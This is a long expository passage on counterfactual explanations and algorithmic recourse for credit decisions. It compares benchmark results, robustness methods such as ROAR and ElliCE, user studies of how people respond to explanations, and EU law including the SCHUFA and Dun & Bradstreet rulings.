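RecourseBench, Ahmed and colleagues' benchmark for comparing recourse methods, uses typical definitions. Suppose there are N refused cases. For case i, xᵢ is the person's record and xᵢ' is the counterfactual a method found. The model is f, and y* is the desired decision.

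| Measure | Formula | Better if |
|---|---|---|
| Validity | (1/N) Σ 1[f(xᵢ') = y*] | high |
| Proximity | (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ'‖₂ | low |
| Sparsity | (1/N) Σ ‖xᵢ − xᵢ'‖₀ | low |
| Plausibility | (1/N) Σ (1/k) Σⱼ ‖xᵢ' − zᵢⱼ‖₂ | low |

The expression 1[…] equals 1 if the statement in brackets is true and 0 otherwise, so validity is the share of cases in which the decision changes. ‖·‖₂ is the L2 distance and ‖·‖₀ is the number of features that differ. In the last row, zᵢⱼ is the j-th nearest training case to the counterfactual, and k is 5.

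A method can do well on any one of these measures and still be useless. For example, telling every refused applicant to become as rich as the bank's richest customer would give a validity of 100%, but almost none of them could do it.

Proximity depends on how the features are scaled. RecourseBench rescales each numerical feature to run from 0 to 1. If a bank's customers earn between £10,000 and £510,000, a pay rise of £20,000 counts as 0.04, and a single very high earner makes everyone's pay rises count for less. A move from tenant to homeowner counts as a Euclidean distance of 1.41 if the data store each housing category in its own 0-or-1 column, because one column changes from 1 to 0 and another from 0 to 1.

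For the same reason, the sparsity formula counts that move as two changes. It counts a rise of £100 and a rise of £100,000 as one change each.

The plausibility formula does not account for which decision the neighbouring cases received or how far they are from the applicant. On RecourseBench's Credit dataset, with a linear model, a generative method called CFVAE produced the counterfactuals closest to real cases. But it changed nearly 13 of the 20 features, and its counterfactuals were about 17 times as far from the applicants as those from Wachter and colleagues' method.

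### Four methods on the same cases

RecourseBench covers 27 methods, four datasets and four kinds of model, in about 200 combinations. For each combination, Ahmed and colleagues randomly sampled up to 50 people the model had refused. The table compares four of the methods on a neural network. CoGS looks for sparse counterfactuals.

| | Valid | Features changed | Distance from person | Distance from real cases | Total seconds |
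|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| **COMPAS, 7 features** | | | | | |
| Wachter et al. | 74% | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 40 |
| CoGS | 100% | 1.1 | 0.22 | 0.01 | 1.2 |
| DiCE | 100% | 1.2 | 0.44 | 0.02 | 255 |
| FACE | 84% | 1.0 | 0.07 | 0.01 | 1.3 |
| **Credit, 20 features** | | | | | |
| Wachter et al. | 70% | 7.9 | 0.17 | 0.21 | 38 |
| CoGS | 98% | 1.3 | 0.42 | 0.39 | 1.5 |
| DiCE | 100% | 7.8 | 1.08 | 0.32 | 349 |
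| FACE | 90% | 6.4 | 0.47 | 0.15 | 1.2 |

With a linear model, Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded for everyone on both datasets, but it changed nearly eight features on Credit. Minimising a MAD-weighted L1 distance in a linear model should normally change only one. CoGS found a valid one-feature counterfactual for all 50 applicants with the same model, so most of the eight changes were unnecessary. Either the search did not reach the best solution or this version of the method uses a different distance.

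CoGS would best suit an applicant who wants a short list of changes, but on Credit its counterfactuals were the farthest from real cases, while FACE's were the closest. DiCE always found a valid counterfactual, but a distant one. In a separate test on German Credit, with up to five counterfactuals per person, all of DiCE's were valid and no two were the same.

### Who is missing from the averages

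The distances in the table are not quite comparable, because Ahmed and colleagues average them only over the people for whom a method succeeded, so a method can look better on proximity because it fails more often. On COMPAS, the 0.07 for Wachter and colleagues' method leaves out the 13 people for whom it failed, who may well have been the farthest from the decision boundary. CoGS found a counterfactual for all 50 people, so its average includes those 13. With the linear model, where both methods succeeded for everyone, their average distances were almost the same, at 0.16 and 0.17.

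The running times in Ahmed and colleagues' results are totals for all the cases. For Wachter and colleagues' method, the neural-network results show about 40 seconds for 50 people, or about 0.8 seconds each, which is consistent with Ahmed and colleagues' statement that the method consistently finishes in under a second. By the same calculation, DiCE needed five to seven seconds per person, so their description of it as taking hundreds of seconds is true only of the total.

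On the other two datasets, the success of Wachter and colleagues' method depended heavily on the data. It succeeded for at least 95% of cases on the Boston house-price data, but for only 68% with the linear model and 44% with the neural network on the Adult census data.

To test stability, Ahmed and colleagues ran the methods on four different samples of people from COMPAS. They conclude that the results are reliable because the four runs differ little from one another, but these runs do not match the main results. With the neural network, Wachter and colleagues' method succeeded for 87.5% of people on average, and the runs were too similar for any to have been as low as 74%. DiCE's average distance was 1.33, three times the figure in the main results. Something other than the choice of people must have differed between these runs and the main ones.

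### Default settings and rebuilt methods

Ahmed and colleagues mostly used the settings in each method's original paper or code, because tuning 27 methods would have taken too long. A method's low score on a dataset may therefore reflect poor settings for that dataset. They encourage users to tune the methods themselves.

The researchers also had to rebuild some methods, and RecourseBench, unlike most benchmarks, records how well each rebuilt method reproduces the original results. They had no original code or data for Wachter and colleagues' method, so they tested their version on a small artificial problem. The versions with and without MAD weighting both reversed the decision, and the weighting reduced the change in one heavily penalised feature from 0.24 to 0.003. They did not reproduce the results for the law students or the women at risk of diabetes. FACE also passed only an artificial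 test. The failure rates of 26% and 30% on the neural network are therefore results for one implementation with one set of settings.

RecourseBench does not include SEDC, Keane and Smyth's case-based method or CFproto.

### A benchmark with the case-based method and CFproto

*CEL* (Furman, Lenkiewicz and colleagues, 2026), published a month later, does include the last two in its benchmark of 14 methods and 18 datasets. The researchers split each dataset into five parts, train on four and explain decisions in the fifth, repeating this until they have used each part for the explanations. They average the results over logistic regression and a neural network.

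For individual decisions, they report results on seven datasets mainly as rankings:

- **Distance:** CADEX, a method based on adversarial examples, came closest to the original cases. The case-based method's counterfactuals were much farther away.
- **Features changed:** DiCE changed the fewest, followed by CFproto and CADEX.
- **Plausibility:** C-CHVAE and PPCEF, both of which use generative models, did well.
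- **Time:** C-CHVAE was the fastest of the methods in this comparison, at 11.7 seconds on average, and CFproto the slowest, at 474 seconds. Furman and colleagues consider CFproto impractical for large-scale use.

The case-based method is not among the sparsest, which is odd because Keane and Smyth limit it to two changes. The rebuilt version may not follow the original closely. CFproto ranks well for sparsity in this benchmark, although adding a prototype made counterfactuals less sparse in Van Looveren and Klaise's tests. They compared versions of their own loss, whereas the benchmark compares CFproto with methods that may change even more features.

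The plausibility ranking favours PPCEF. Furman and colleagues measure plausibility with a *normalizing flow*, a neural network that estimates how common a combination of values is, and PPCEF also uses one to find its counterfactuals. Two of the benchmark's authors helped develop PPCEF.

The published comparison of methods for classifiers leaves out Wachter and colleagues' method, although the comparison's conclusion describes that method's counterfactuals as close to the original but sometimes unlike real cases. For models that predict a number instead of a class, Wachter and colleagues' method was about as accurate as the only other method compared and nine times faster.

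Neither benchmark includes SEDC. Its main comparisons, such as the one by Ramon and colleagues, use text, behavioural records or images, so they provide little evidence of how it would perform on loan data.

### Why a valid counterfactual can stop working

A search for the nearest counterfactual stops as soon as the decision changes, so its result lies on the decision boundary or just past it. A small change in the model or in the person's record can put the result back on the wrong side. The second invented lender's counterfactual, an income of £50,000 with nothing else changed, scores exactly 0, the lowest score the lender accepts.

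| What happens | Income weight | Job weight | Income reached | Score | Decision |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Nothing changes | 0.050 | 0.10 | £50,000 | 0 | grant |
| The lender retrains the model | 0.049 | 0.10 | £50,000 | −0.05 | refuse |
| Another model replaces it | 0.045 | 0.15 | £50,000 | −0.15 | refuse |
| She falls slightly short | 0.050 | 0.10 | £49,000 | −0.05 | refuse |

Lenders retrain their models when they get new data or correct old data, and the weights shift each time. The case in the third row can happen even if the data stay the same. Many different models can fit one dataset almost equally well, which statisticians call the *Rashomon effect*. A lender could replace its model with one that gives more weight to job stability and less to income. Overall accuracy might not change, but the applicant who raised her income would still be refused.

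In the last row, the model is the same, but her pay rise was £1,000 smaller than she hoped. None of the four measures above would reveal any of this, because they use only the current model and assume that she reaches the exact values in the counterfactual.

### ROAR: preparing for the worst model

Upadhyay, Joshi and Lakkaraju (2021), in *Towards Robust and Reliable Algorithmic Recourse*, describe ROAR as the first method designed to survive changes to the model. It looks for an altered record x'' that makes the following quantity as small as possible:

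max over δ in Δ of [loss(f₍δ₎(x''), 1)] + λ × cost(x, x'')

Here Δ is the set of changes to the model's weights that the lender considers possible, and f₍δ₎ is the model after one such change, δ. The loss is large when the changed model is likely to refuse x''. Because of the maximum, only the most unfavourable change counts. λ multiplies the cost, which is usually a distance, whereas in Wachter and colleagues' loss λ multiplies the gap in the score.

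The search alternates between two opponents:

1. Start from the applicant's real record.
2. Find the permitted change in the weights that does the most harm to the current x''.
3. With those weights, move x'' a small step in the direction that lowers the loss and the cost together.
4. Repeat steps 2 and 3 until the total stops falling.

Developers train classifiers against adversarial examples in much the same way, except that there the opponent changes the data instead of the weights.

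Suppose the second lender expects each of its three weights to move by at most 0.005. The worst case for the applicant is an income weight of 0.045, a job weight of 0.095 and a debt weight of −0.025. With these weights, an income of £50,000 gives a score of −0.31. To be sure of the loan, she would need an income of £56,900, which is £6,900 more. Income is still the best feature to change, so the safer counterfactual is as sparse as the original.

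For a non-linear model, ROAR first fits a linear approximation around the applicant, as LIME does, and applies the procedure to that. The protection then depends on how accurate the approximation is, and it may be inaccurate near the counterfactual.

Upadhyay and colleagues tested ROAR on models retrained on corrected data, later data or data from another place. They report that its advice stayed valid much more often than that of existing methods, without taking substantially more effort to follow. They also prove an upper limit on the extra effort, under certain assumptions.

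### What the protection costs

Later tests found ROAR much more expensive. In RecourseBench, with a linear model on Credit, its counterfactuals were four times as far from the applicants as those of Wachter and colleagues' method. It changed every feature on all four datasets. On Credit these include sex and age group, which the benchmark marks as unchangeable. (The count includes even tiny changes, so some of them may be negligible.)

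*Perfect Counterfactuals in Imperfect Worlds* (2024) considers people who follow advice inexactly. ROAR was not designed for this, but with linear models nearly all its counterfactuals remained valid. They changed at least half the features, though, and were up to 30 times as far from the original input as those from the paper's own method. With a neural network, the average distance for ROAR could exceed the distance between the two most different people in the dataset.

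Kyaw, Kayastha and Jabbari (2025) show in *Optimal Robust Recourse with Lᵖ-Bounded Model Change* that much of this extra change comes from ROAR's search rather than from robustness itself. ROAR moves in small steps and can stop at a poor solution. They consider models whose weights differ from the current ones by at most a fixed total. The worst such model puts the whole difference on a single weight, the one for the feature with the largest value, so each feature has only two possibilities, a higher weight or a lower one. For 20 features, the method solves 40 simple optimisation problems and keeps the answer that requires the smallest change.

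Kyaw and colleagues' method finds the optimal solution for linear models such as logistic regression. They compare solutions by the worst-case loss plus λ times the L1 distance. ROAR's total was between 21% and 100% above the optimum on German Credit, and between 63% and 2,500% above it on data about loans to small businesses. The optimal counterfactuals were also sparser. For neural networks, their method also relies on a linear approximation and doesn't guarantee an optimal solution.

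### How much advice survives new data

RecourseBench includes a test of seven methods designed for robustness. Ahmed and colleagues found counterfactuals for a model trained on German Credit, then checked them against a second model trained on a corrected version of the same dataset. *Future validity* is the share of all cases in which both models give the desired decision. The table shows the results for neural networks. Its last column is the second divided by the first.

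| | Valid at first | Future validity | Share of valid advice that survived |
|---|---|---|---|
| LARR | 100% | 100% | 100% |
| RBR | 100% | 76% | 76% |
| CVAS | 92% | 70% | 76% |
| TReX | 100% | 70% | 70% |
| ROAR | 90% | 68% | 76% |
| APAS | 92% | 42% | 46% |
| PROBE | 60% | 34% | 57% |

Even with methods built to survive retraining, about a quarter or more of the valid advice usually failed after the data were corrected. The test included no ordinary methods, such as Wachter and colleagues', so it does not measure how much the extra protection helped.

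The exception, LARR, comes from *Learning-Augmented Robust Algorithmic Recourse* (2024) and can use a prediction of the future model, even an unreliable one. Kyaw and colleagues, two of whom also worked on LARR, point out that it offers no concrete way to obtain such a prediction. LARR's perfect score also did not carry over to the COMPAS data, where it found no valid counterfactual for anyone when the model was a neural network.

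### ElliCE: considering only models that fit the data

ROAR allows for any weight change up to a certain size, including changes that would make the model much less accurate. A lender is unlikely to adopt such a model. *ElliCE* (Turbal, Voitsitska and Semenova, 2026) therefore protects the applicant only against models that fit the training data nearly as well as the current one.

They first allow the training loss to rise by a small amount, ε. The models within this limit form the *Rashomon set*, which is usually too complicated to describe exactly, but near the current model it is roughly an ellipsoid, a stretched ball. It is narrow in directions where small weight changes quickly worsen the fit and wide in directions where the data barely constrain the weights. The *Hessian* matrix, H, describes this shape.

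For a linear model, the lowest score that any model in the ellipsoid gives to a record x has a simple formula:

lowest score = current model's score − √(2ε × xᵀH⁻¹x)

The formula follows from a change of coordinates that turns the ellipsoid into a ball with radius √(2ε). The score depends linearly on the weights, so its lowest value is at the edge of the ball, opposite the direction in which it rises fastest. The subtracted term is a safety margin that is larger for records whose scores the training data constrain less, and it doubles when ε quadruples.

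ElliCE looks for the record closest to the applicant's whose lowest score still reaches the threshold. It can search freely or choose among training cases. Turbal and colleagues prove that increasing this kind of protection by raising ε always requires a larger change. For a neural network, the method treats only the last layer's weights as uncertain.

The table shows results for a neural network trained on the Pima diabetes data, which Wachter and colleagues also used. A counterfactual counts as robust only if it is valid for every replacement model in the test.

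| Replacement models | ElliCE: robust | ElliCE: distance | ROAR: robust | ROAR: distance |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| Retrained from new random starting weights | 98% | 2.15 | 86% | 1.86 |
| Random changes to the weights | 99% | 3.05 | 40% | 1.86 |
| Deliberately unfavourable changes | 98% | 3.22 | 31% | 1.86 |

ElliCE's counterfactuals were 16% to 73% farther from the original than ROAR's. Unlike in the other studies, ROAR's counterfactuals here were fairly close to the original and less robust. Turbal and colleagues tuned every method on each dataset, so the distance and robustness of a method's counterfactuals can differ between studies.

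The guarantee covers only models inside the ellipsoid, and some models that fit well may lie outside it. On COMPAS, when ElliCE had to choose among real cases, only 43% of its counterfactuals for a neural network survived the deliberately unfavourable changes. With a different setting for the Hessian, nearly 100% survived.

Robust advice can still be impractical. In an example from German Credit, a 44-year-old man had asked for 10,127 Deutschmarks over 48 months. ElliCE's first suggestion was to borrow 7,584 over 37 months, be ten years older and hold 0.29 existing loans. When the researchers held constant his age and other features he could not change, the suggested loan fell to 7,073 over about 35 months, and he also had to register a telephone. ElliCE can look for a shorter list of changes by allowing one feature to change, then two, and so on, starting with the most influential, until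 the result is robust.

### Models built to pass an audit

An auditor can use the same measures to check whether a lender treats groups fairly, for example by comparing the average distance to a counterfactual for men and women. The comparison is reliable only if the search finds counterfactuals about as close as the closest that exist. Slack and colleagues showed in 2021 that a model's builder can exploit a search that misses much closer ones.

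Researchers have trained models for which standard searches found counterfactuals at similar distances for two groups, so an audit would suggest equal treatment. But when they made a small, specific change to the records before starting the search, it found much easier counterfactuals for one of the groups. A lender that knew about this change could offer its preferred applicants an easier route to approval that the auditor would not see.

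The trick works because a search that moves in small steps may find a different counterfactual when it starts from a different point. An exact search, such as Khouna and colleagues' for tree ensembles, would find the easier change from the original record. Auditors can't yet rely on such a search for large neural networks, so equal averages from a standard method are weak evidence that both groups have equally easy recourse.

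## Testing explanations on people

Benchmarks favour counterfactuals that are close to the original case and change few features, because researchers expect people to want them. Only experiments with people can test that expectation, and the experiments so far have measured different things. A person can like an explanation but learn little about the model from it, or understand the model and still not get a better decision.

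### Why researchers expect people to want few changes

Keane and Smyth noted in 2020 that AI researchers usually defend short lists of changed features by pointing to the limits of working memory. Wachter and colleagues cite a 1956 paper on those limits by the psychologist George Miller, but they use it to question whether anyone could explain a large network's logic to a layperson. They argue that changing few features makes the result easier to communicate and understand, but they cite no experiment to support this. Miller's limit of about seven items would still leave room for several changes.

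Keane and Smyth base their limit of two changes on research into how people learn categories. People learn to sort unfamiliar items more easily when the items they compare differ in only one feature. Keane and Smyth mention an exception for people who already know how the features are connected. This exception may apply to many loan applicants, since they know that pay tends to rise with experience.

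According to Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima's *Reassessing Evaluation Functions in Algorithmic Recourse* (2024), other researchers rely on Tim Miller's survey, which reports that people prefer explanations with few causes. Warren's doctoral thesis, *User-centred Counterfactual Explanations for Explainable AI* (2024), broadly confirms, in experiments with 213 and 313 people, that people prefer simple explanations. However, the preference depended on factors such as how probable the explanation was and whether it dealt with causes or effects.

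These arguments all came from general psychology. Keane and Smyth acknowledged that nobody had specifically tested whether counterfactual explanations of AI decisions are better when they change few features.

### How often researchers test their methods on users

Keane, Kenny and colleagues (2021), in *If Only We Had Better Counterfactual Explanations*, reviewed 117 papers and found user studies in 36. Researchers tested their own proposed method in 25 papers and compared methods in only seven. The review's abstract gives 21% as the share of methods tested on users, and later papers repeat this, but 25 is 21% of the 117 papers, not of the 100 methods the review counts. Many of the studies had too few participants or used unsuitable statistics. Few researchers specified an ideal number of changes, and those who did gave figures ranging from one or two to 30.

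It is hard to tell whether the situation has improved. Tominaga and colleagues describe a gradual increase in user studies, but say that few examine whether people would accept the advice or act on it. The number of methods has also grown, and *Counterfactual Explanations May Not Be the Best Algorithmic Recourse Approach* (Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos, 2025) puts it at more than 350. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* (Kenny, Anzagira and colleagues, 2026) says there has been "no serious benchmarking", either by computation or with people, of the formulas that estimate how much effort a change takes. Kenny also worked on the 2021 review.

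### One change or several

The first direct tests of how many changes people prefer came in 2020 from Maximilian Förster and colleagues at the University of Ulm, who varied the number of changes in the explanations they showed. According to Keane and colleagues, people rated explanations with two or three changes much higher than those with one. *Features of Explainability* (Warren, Keane and Byrne, 2022), apparently describing the same research, puts the preferred number at three or four. The discrepancy is odd because Keane co-wrote both summaries, but neither reports a preference for a single change. The 2021 review, which Keane and Smyth co-wrote, therefore suggests counting explanations with up to three changes as good.

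In a later experiment, reported in *Designing User-Centric Metrics for Evaluation of Counterfactual Explanations* (2025), Choudhury, Leicht and colleagues asked 20 crowdworkers to imagine 20 refused loan applications and choose between two ways of reversing each refusal. The applications had five features: income, credit score, employment type, education and loan amount. Participants chose the option closer to the original application in about 64% of cases and the one with fewer changes in about 69%.

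Both measures predicted people's choices better than the 50% expected by chance, and the number of changes did slightly better than distance. Choudhury and colleagues nevertheless conclude that neither measure captures what people want. They had picked the pairs so that the farther option always looked easier under another measure, which weighted each feature by how hard they thought it was to change. Participants chose that option only 36% of the time, so the experiment is stronger evidence against the researchers' guesses about effort than against plain distance.

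The participants' comments show why one set of weights cannot suit everyone. One participant would rather have moved from the private sector to a government job than asked for a smaller loan. Two others ranked the features by how willing they were to change them, and put credit score at nearly opposite ends.

### Asking each person what is hard

Choudhury and colleagues then interviewed 41 people twice, for about an hour each time. In the first interview, participants chose between two pieces of advice in each of 25 scenarios, and the researchers used these choices to estimate how much weight each person gave each feature. In the second interview, the researchers offered a choice between the nearest counterfactual by plain distance and one that was nearer by the person's own weights. Participants chose the personalised option 80% of the time on average, and only two of the 41 mostly chose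 the other.

This is direct evidence for Barocas and colleagues' argument that a scale taken from a lender's data cannot measure an individual's effort. However, the participants were a narrow group because the researchers recruited them through student mailing lists, social media and personal contacts.

The interviewers also increased the suggested change step by step until the participant refused it or switched to the alternative. One participant would not consider any credit score above 780, because getting there would take years of on-time payments. Another could not raise their income by more than 20% without changing jobs. Participants chose an exact figure such as $5,257.29 about as often as a rounded one such as $5,500, and one explained that they "prefer better numbers rather than nicer looking numbers".

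From these results, Choudhury and colleagues built a model of how people choose. It first discards any option that exceeds one of the person's limits, then picks the one with the smallest personally weighted distance. Both options were acceptable to the participant in only 32 of 369 cases, and the model correctly predicted 27 of those 32 choices. The researchers had used the same interviews to design the model, and they say it still needs testing on new data.

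Few lenders would interview every refused applicant for an hour. *An Evaluation of Cost Functions for Algorithmic Recourse* proposes using large language models instead of people to estimate how hard a change is. This would be cheaper, but Choudhury and colleagues' participants disagreed with one another, so a language model given no information about the applicant can at best produce a typical answer. That would have the same problem as fixed weights.

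### Predicting what the model will do

Researchers can measure how well people understand a model by asking them to predict its decisions. Warren and colleagues did this with 127 people and an imaginary drink-driving app, which used the same five features as the app in Keane and Smyth's example.

Participants first predicted the app's decision in 40 cases. After each prediction they saw the right answer, in one of three forms. One group got a counterfactual, for example that John would have been under the limit if he had drunk 3 units of alcohol instead of 4. Another got a causal explanation, for example that John was over the limit because he had drunk 4 units. A control group learned only that he was over the limit. Everyone then predicted 40 new cases without feedback, and rated their satisfaction and trust.

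| | Correct predictions | Satisfaction score | Trust score |
|---|---|---|---|
| Counterfactual explanation | 63.6% | 27.8 | 26.2 |
| Causal explanation | 61.4% | 22.8 | 20.2 |
| Outcome only | 59.0% | 25.9 | 23.1 |

Counterfactuals helped slightly. The group that saw them got about two more predictions right in every 40 than the control group. The causal group's accuracy did not differ significantly from either of the other groups'. Since guessing between "over" and "under" would be right half the time, none of the groups understood the app well, even though each counterfactual changed only one feature.

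People rated counterfactuals as more satisfying and trustworthy than causal explanations, although the two groups predicted about equally well. They were not significantly more satisfied with a counterfactual than with the outcome alone. Measuring only satisfaction would therefore have put causal explanations last, below no explanation, and missed the small improvement in prediction that counterfactuals gave over the outcome alone.

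Later results are similar. Warren's thesis adds experiments with 136 and 211 people and concludes that counterfactuals improve understanding slightly more than causal explanations do. *How people reason with counterfactual and causal explanations for Artificial Intelligence decisions* (Celar and Byrne, 2023) reports four experiments with 731 people in total. Participants judged counterfactuals more helpful than causal explanations, but they predicted the AI's decisions no better with counterfactuals.

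People can also feel that they understand a system when they don't. Warren and colleagues describe an experiment by van der Waa and colleagues (2021) with a simulated app that recommended insulin doses. Participants who saw a rule contrasting the recommended dose with another reported understanding the system better than those who saw no explanation. But they were no better at predicting its advice, and they tended to follow it even when it was wrong.

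### Categories and quantities

In the alcohol experiment, people made more accurate predictions about sex and a full or empty stomach than about quantities such as weight and drinking time. They also improved with practice on the two categories but not on the quantities. This happened in all three groups, so the counterfactuals did not cause it. Warren and colleagues suspect that the number of possible values explains the difference, since sex and stomach each had two while drinking time had 60.

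Choudhury and colleagues report that Warren, Byrne and Keane (2023), in *Categorical and continuous features in counterfactual explanations of AI systems*, also found that people understood counterfactuals with only categorical changes more easily than those that mixed categorical and continuous changes. Most computational methods ignore this distinction, or turn categories into numbers. Warren and colleagues suggest that an applicant may understand advice to move her credit score from "bad" to "good" better than advice to raise it from 3.4 to 4.6.

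This may help someone understand a decision without helping her plan what to do next. An applicant can't work out from "good" how much she has to improve. The feature that people in the experiment predicted best was sex, which a refused applicant cannot change to get a loan.

### Judging whether a decision is fair

Two early studies tested whether explanations make decisions seem fairer. According to Warren and colleagues, Binns and colleagues found in 2018 that people considered it fairer and more appropriate to learn how the inputs would have to change than to see a similar past case. Dodge and colleagues (2019) compared four styles of explanation for biased and unbiased classifiers. Counterfactual explanations had the largest effect, raising people's ratings of fairness and helping them notice unfair treatment in particular cases. As Brughmans and colleagues note, Dodge and colleagues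 nevertheless concluded that no single style suits everyone, because a style's usefulness depends on the user's background and expertise.

A higher fairness rating is an improvement only if it is justified. Keane and colleagues cite Lakkaraju and Bastani (2020), who misled people into trusting a model more by giving them explanations that omitted sensitive features such as race and gender. Their explanations were not counterfactuals, but a sparse counterfactual could mislead people in the same way. In Wachter and colleagues' experiment, the explanation for the second law student mentioned only an exam score, although the prediction also depended on race.

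### Accepting advice and intending to follow it

Tominaga and colleagues ran a study that more closely resembled a real refusal. They recruited 362 people in Japan who were interested in a car loan and asked them to imagine applying for one worth a third of their annual income. Participants entered their own details, and the system refused every application. Each participant then saw five suggestions that differed in distance and rated how willing they were to accept each one and to act on it.

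People's willingness to accept a suggestion was unrelated to its distance. Their willingness to act on it was highest at the smallest distance and the same at all larger ones. This gives some support to offering the nearest counterfactual. But if people are equally reluctant to make moderate and large changes, a method that cuts the average distance by a third may not make anyone more likely to act.

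Tominaga and colleagues may have weakened the link between distance and acceptance by the way they chose their suggestions. Under a hidden rule, loans above a quarter of the applicant's income were refused, so they drew the suggestions from the profiles of people whose incomes were at least a third higher. But the suggestions concerned 16 other facts, including job rank, working hours, English test scores and whether the person used LinkedIn, which affected the decision only through income. A participant told to start using LinkedIn to get a car loan had reason to reject the advice, however small the change.

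In another car-loan experiment, with 534 people, Tominaga, Yamashita and Kurashima asked participants whether they accepted the refusal before showing them any advice. Those who did not accept it found the advice less reasonable and less feasible, and tended to remain opposed to the refusal. Some changed their minds when they felt that the advice explained the lender's criteria or offered a realistic plan.

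None of these participants had been refused a real loan. Experiments like these can show which explanations people understand and which trade-offs they prefer, and random assignment allows a fair comparison between formats, but they can't show what people will do. Someone who says she would stay in her job for two more years doesn't have to do it, and crowdworkers who judge an invented applicant's options know nothing about that applicant's children, debts or employer. To find out whether an explanation helps people get loans, a lender would have to randomly assign different explanations to refused applicants and record who reapplied, who succeeded and who repaid. Neither Choudhury's group nor Tominaga's did this.

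### Making a better decision

Some experiments have measured what people do with an explanation. In one by Celar and Byrne, participants made their own decisions instead of predicting the AI's, and their decisions were more accurate after counterfactual explanations than after causal ones. In AIhub's 2023 interview *Counterfactual explanations in explainable AI*, the researcher Ulrike Kuhl describes similar benefits from "upward" counterfactuals, which show how a result could have been better. People who received them were more satisfied and motivated and did better at their task. Professionals may react differently. Upadhyay, Lakkaraju and Gajos cite a study in which judges at first misread counterfactual explanations of pre-trial risk scores, then ignored them and relied on their own expertise.

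Upadhyay and colleagues ran the most direct test of counterfactuals as advice. Crowdworkers played career counsellors to students whom a model had rejected for an internship. Each student had a rating from zero to five stars in each of four skills, and every course added one star. Participants chose up to four courses from a three-semester timetable. They earned a bonus only if the student's new application succeeded, and the bonus was larger if the student could reapply sooner.

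The first experiment compared counterfactuals with *reason codes*, short lists of the features that counted most in the decision, similar to the principal reasons that American lenders must give. The model did not account for the timetable. In half of the conditions, following the explanation literally took three semesters, although another choice of courses would have taken two.

Applications succeeded at similar rates whether or not counsellors saw counterfactuals, although Upadhyay and colleagues had expected counterfactuals to help. When the timetable conflicted with the explanation, students whose counsellors saw counterfactuals got their internships later. This is likely because seven different sets of improvements would have reversed each refusal, and the counterfactual showed only one. Counsellors who saw counterfactuals mostly focused on getting the student accepted, while those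 who saw reason codes more often also considered how soon the student could get an internship.

Two follow-up experiments tested ways to improve on reason codes. Adding the relative importance of each feature made no significant difference. Showing two counterfactuals instead of one led to more successful applications than reason codes did, which supports Wachter and colleagues' recommendation to offer several. But it still led to later acceptances when the timetable interfered.

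The researchers designed the timetable to expose this weakness, so the experiments don't show how often it would matter in practice. It could matter often, because no lender knows everything that affects an applicant's plans. Asking people which explanation they preferred would not have revealed the problem, since participants liked reason codes least in all three experiments.

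## Checking an explanation against the law

Participants in Upadhyay and colleagues' experiments liked reason codes least, but American law requires lenders to send refused applicants something very similar. European law calls for a different kind of explanation. In 2017 it was unclear whether people had a right to one, but judges have since answered much of that question.

### The GDPR and the 2017 reading

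The General Data Protection Regulation (GDPR), the EU's main data protection law, deals with automated decisions in several places:

- **Articles 13 and 14** require a company that makes such decisions to tell people so when it collects their data, or after it obtains the data from someone else. It must include "meaningful information about the logic involved" and the likely consequences.
- **Article 15** lets a person ask for the same information at any time, together with a copy of her data.
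- **Article 22** gives people the right not to be subject to a fully automated decision with legal or similarly serious effects. There are exceptions for contracts, explicit consent and decisions that a law authorises. Under the first two, the person can still ask for a human to step in, give her point of view and contest the decision.
- **Recital 71**, part of the non-binding introduction, adds that she should be able to obtain an explanation of the decision.

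Wachter and colleagues argued that this did not create a binding right to an explanation of a particular decision. Only Recital 71 mentions an explanation. The European Parliament had proposed including one in the binding text, but the final version left it out. Wachter and colleagues thought Articles 13 and 14 required only a general overview before any decision, which a company could put in a privacy notice for all its users. Article 15 uses the same words, so they thought it required no more. Europe's data protection authorities supported this reading in their guidelines, which described a duty to provide information about likely consequences "rather than an explanation of a particular decision".

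They also found no link between this information and the right to contest. Articles 13 to 15 refer to paragraphs 1 and 4 of Article 22 but skip paragraph 3, which contains that right, so a company might not have to mention it. It was also unclear what happens when someone contests a decision. An employee might decide the case from scratch, decide after seeing the model's score, or check the data and run the model again. The company might also rerun the model without involving anyone. If an employee makes the new decision, it is no longer fully automated, and the applicant loses her Article 22 safeguards against that decision.

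On this reading, counterfactuals were a voluntary measure that would give people more than the law did, with little burden on companies. Wachter and colleagues suggested that a company could promise by contract to approve an applicant who met the terms of a counterfactual within a set period. This would protect the applicant if the company retrained its model in the meantime.

Andrew Selbst and Julia Powles took the opposite view in *Meaningful Information and the Right to Explanation*, also published in 2017. They argued that a right to meaningful information about a decision's logic is a right to an explanation, whatever the law calls it, and that information is meaningful only if it helps a person use her other rights, including the right to contest the decision. They also rejected a sharp distinction between explaining a system and explaining a decision, because somebody who understands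 how a system works and knows which data went into it can often work out why it produced a particular result.

### When a credit score is itself a decision

Many lenders buy scores from agencies that do not grant or refuse loans themselves. SCHUFA, a German credit agency, scored a loan applicant known in court as OQ, and a bank employee then refused the loan. If the bank's refusal had been the only decision, OQ might have got no explanation. SCHUFA could have said that it decided nothing, and the bank could have said that a human made the decision and that it did not know how SCHUFA calculated the score.

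The Court of Justice of the European Union (CJEU) ruled on this in *OQ v Land Hessen* (2023), usually called the SCHUFA judgment. According to the law firm Michalsons, the court held that calculating a person's probability of repaying is itself an automated decision under Article 22 if another company "draws strongly" on the result when it makes, carries out or ends a contract with that person. Bristows' *Who is making the (automated) decisions?* (2024) adds that the court treated Article 22 as a prohibition in principle, which applies even if the person does not invoke it.

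MediaLaws' *The Schufa ruling* explains that the CJEU left the German court to decide whether the score had determined the refusal, whether an exception allowed the scoring and, if so, whether SCHUFA had met its conditions. The CJEU did not find that SCHUFA had broken the law or settle how much a person may learn about her score.

### What Dun & Bradstreet had to explain

That question came up in the CJEU's *Dun & Bradstreet Austria* (2025). A mobile phone operator had refused CK a contract costing €10 a month because an automated assessment by the credit agency Dun & Bradstreet rated her not creditworthy. The agency told her it had given certain socio-demographic data "equal weighting", and the score it sent her suggested her credit was very good. An Austrian court ruled in 2019 that she was entitled to a better explanation. Dun & Bradstreet provided nothing further, and Vienna's city council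 refused to enforce the ruling.

CK went back to court, which appointed an expert to say what she should receive. The expert's list included her data, the formula, the value assigned to her for each factor and the ranges of data that receive the same value. To let her check this, the agency would also have had to supply scores it produced with the same rule in the six months before and after hers.

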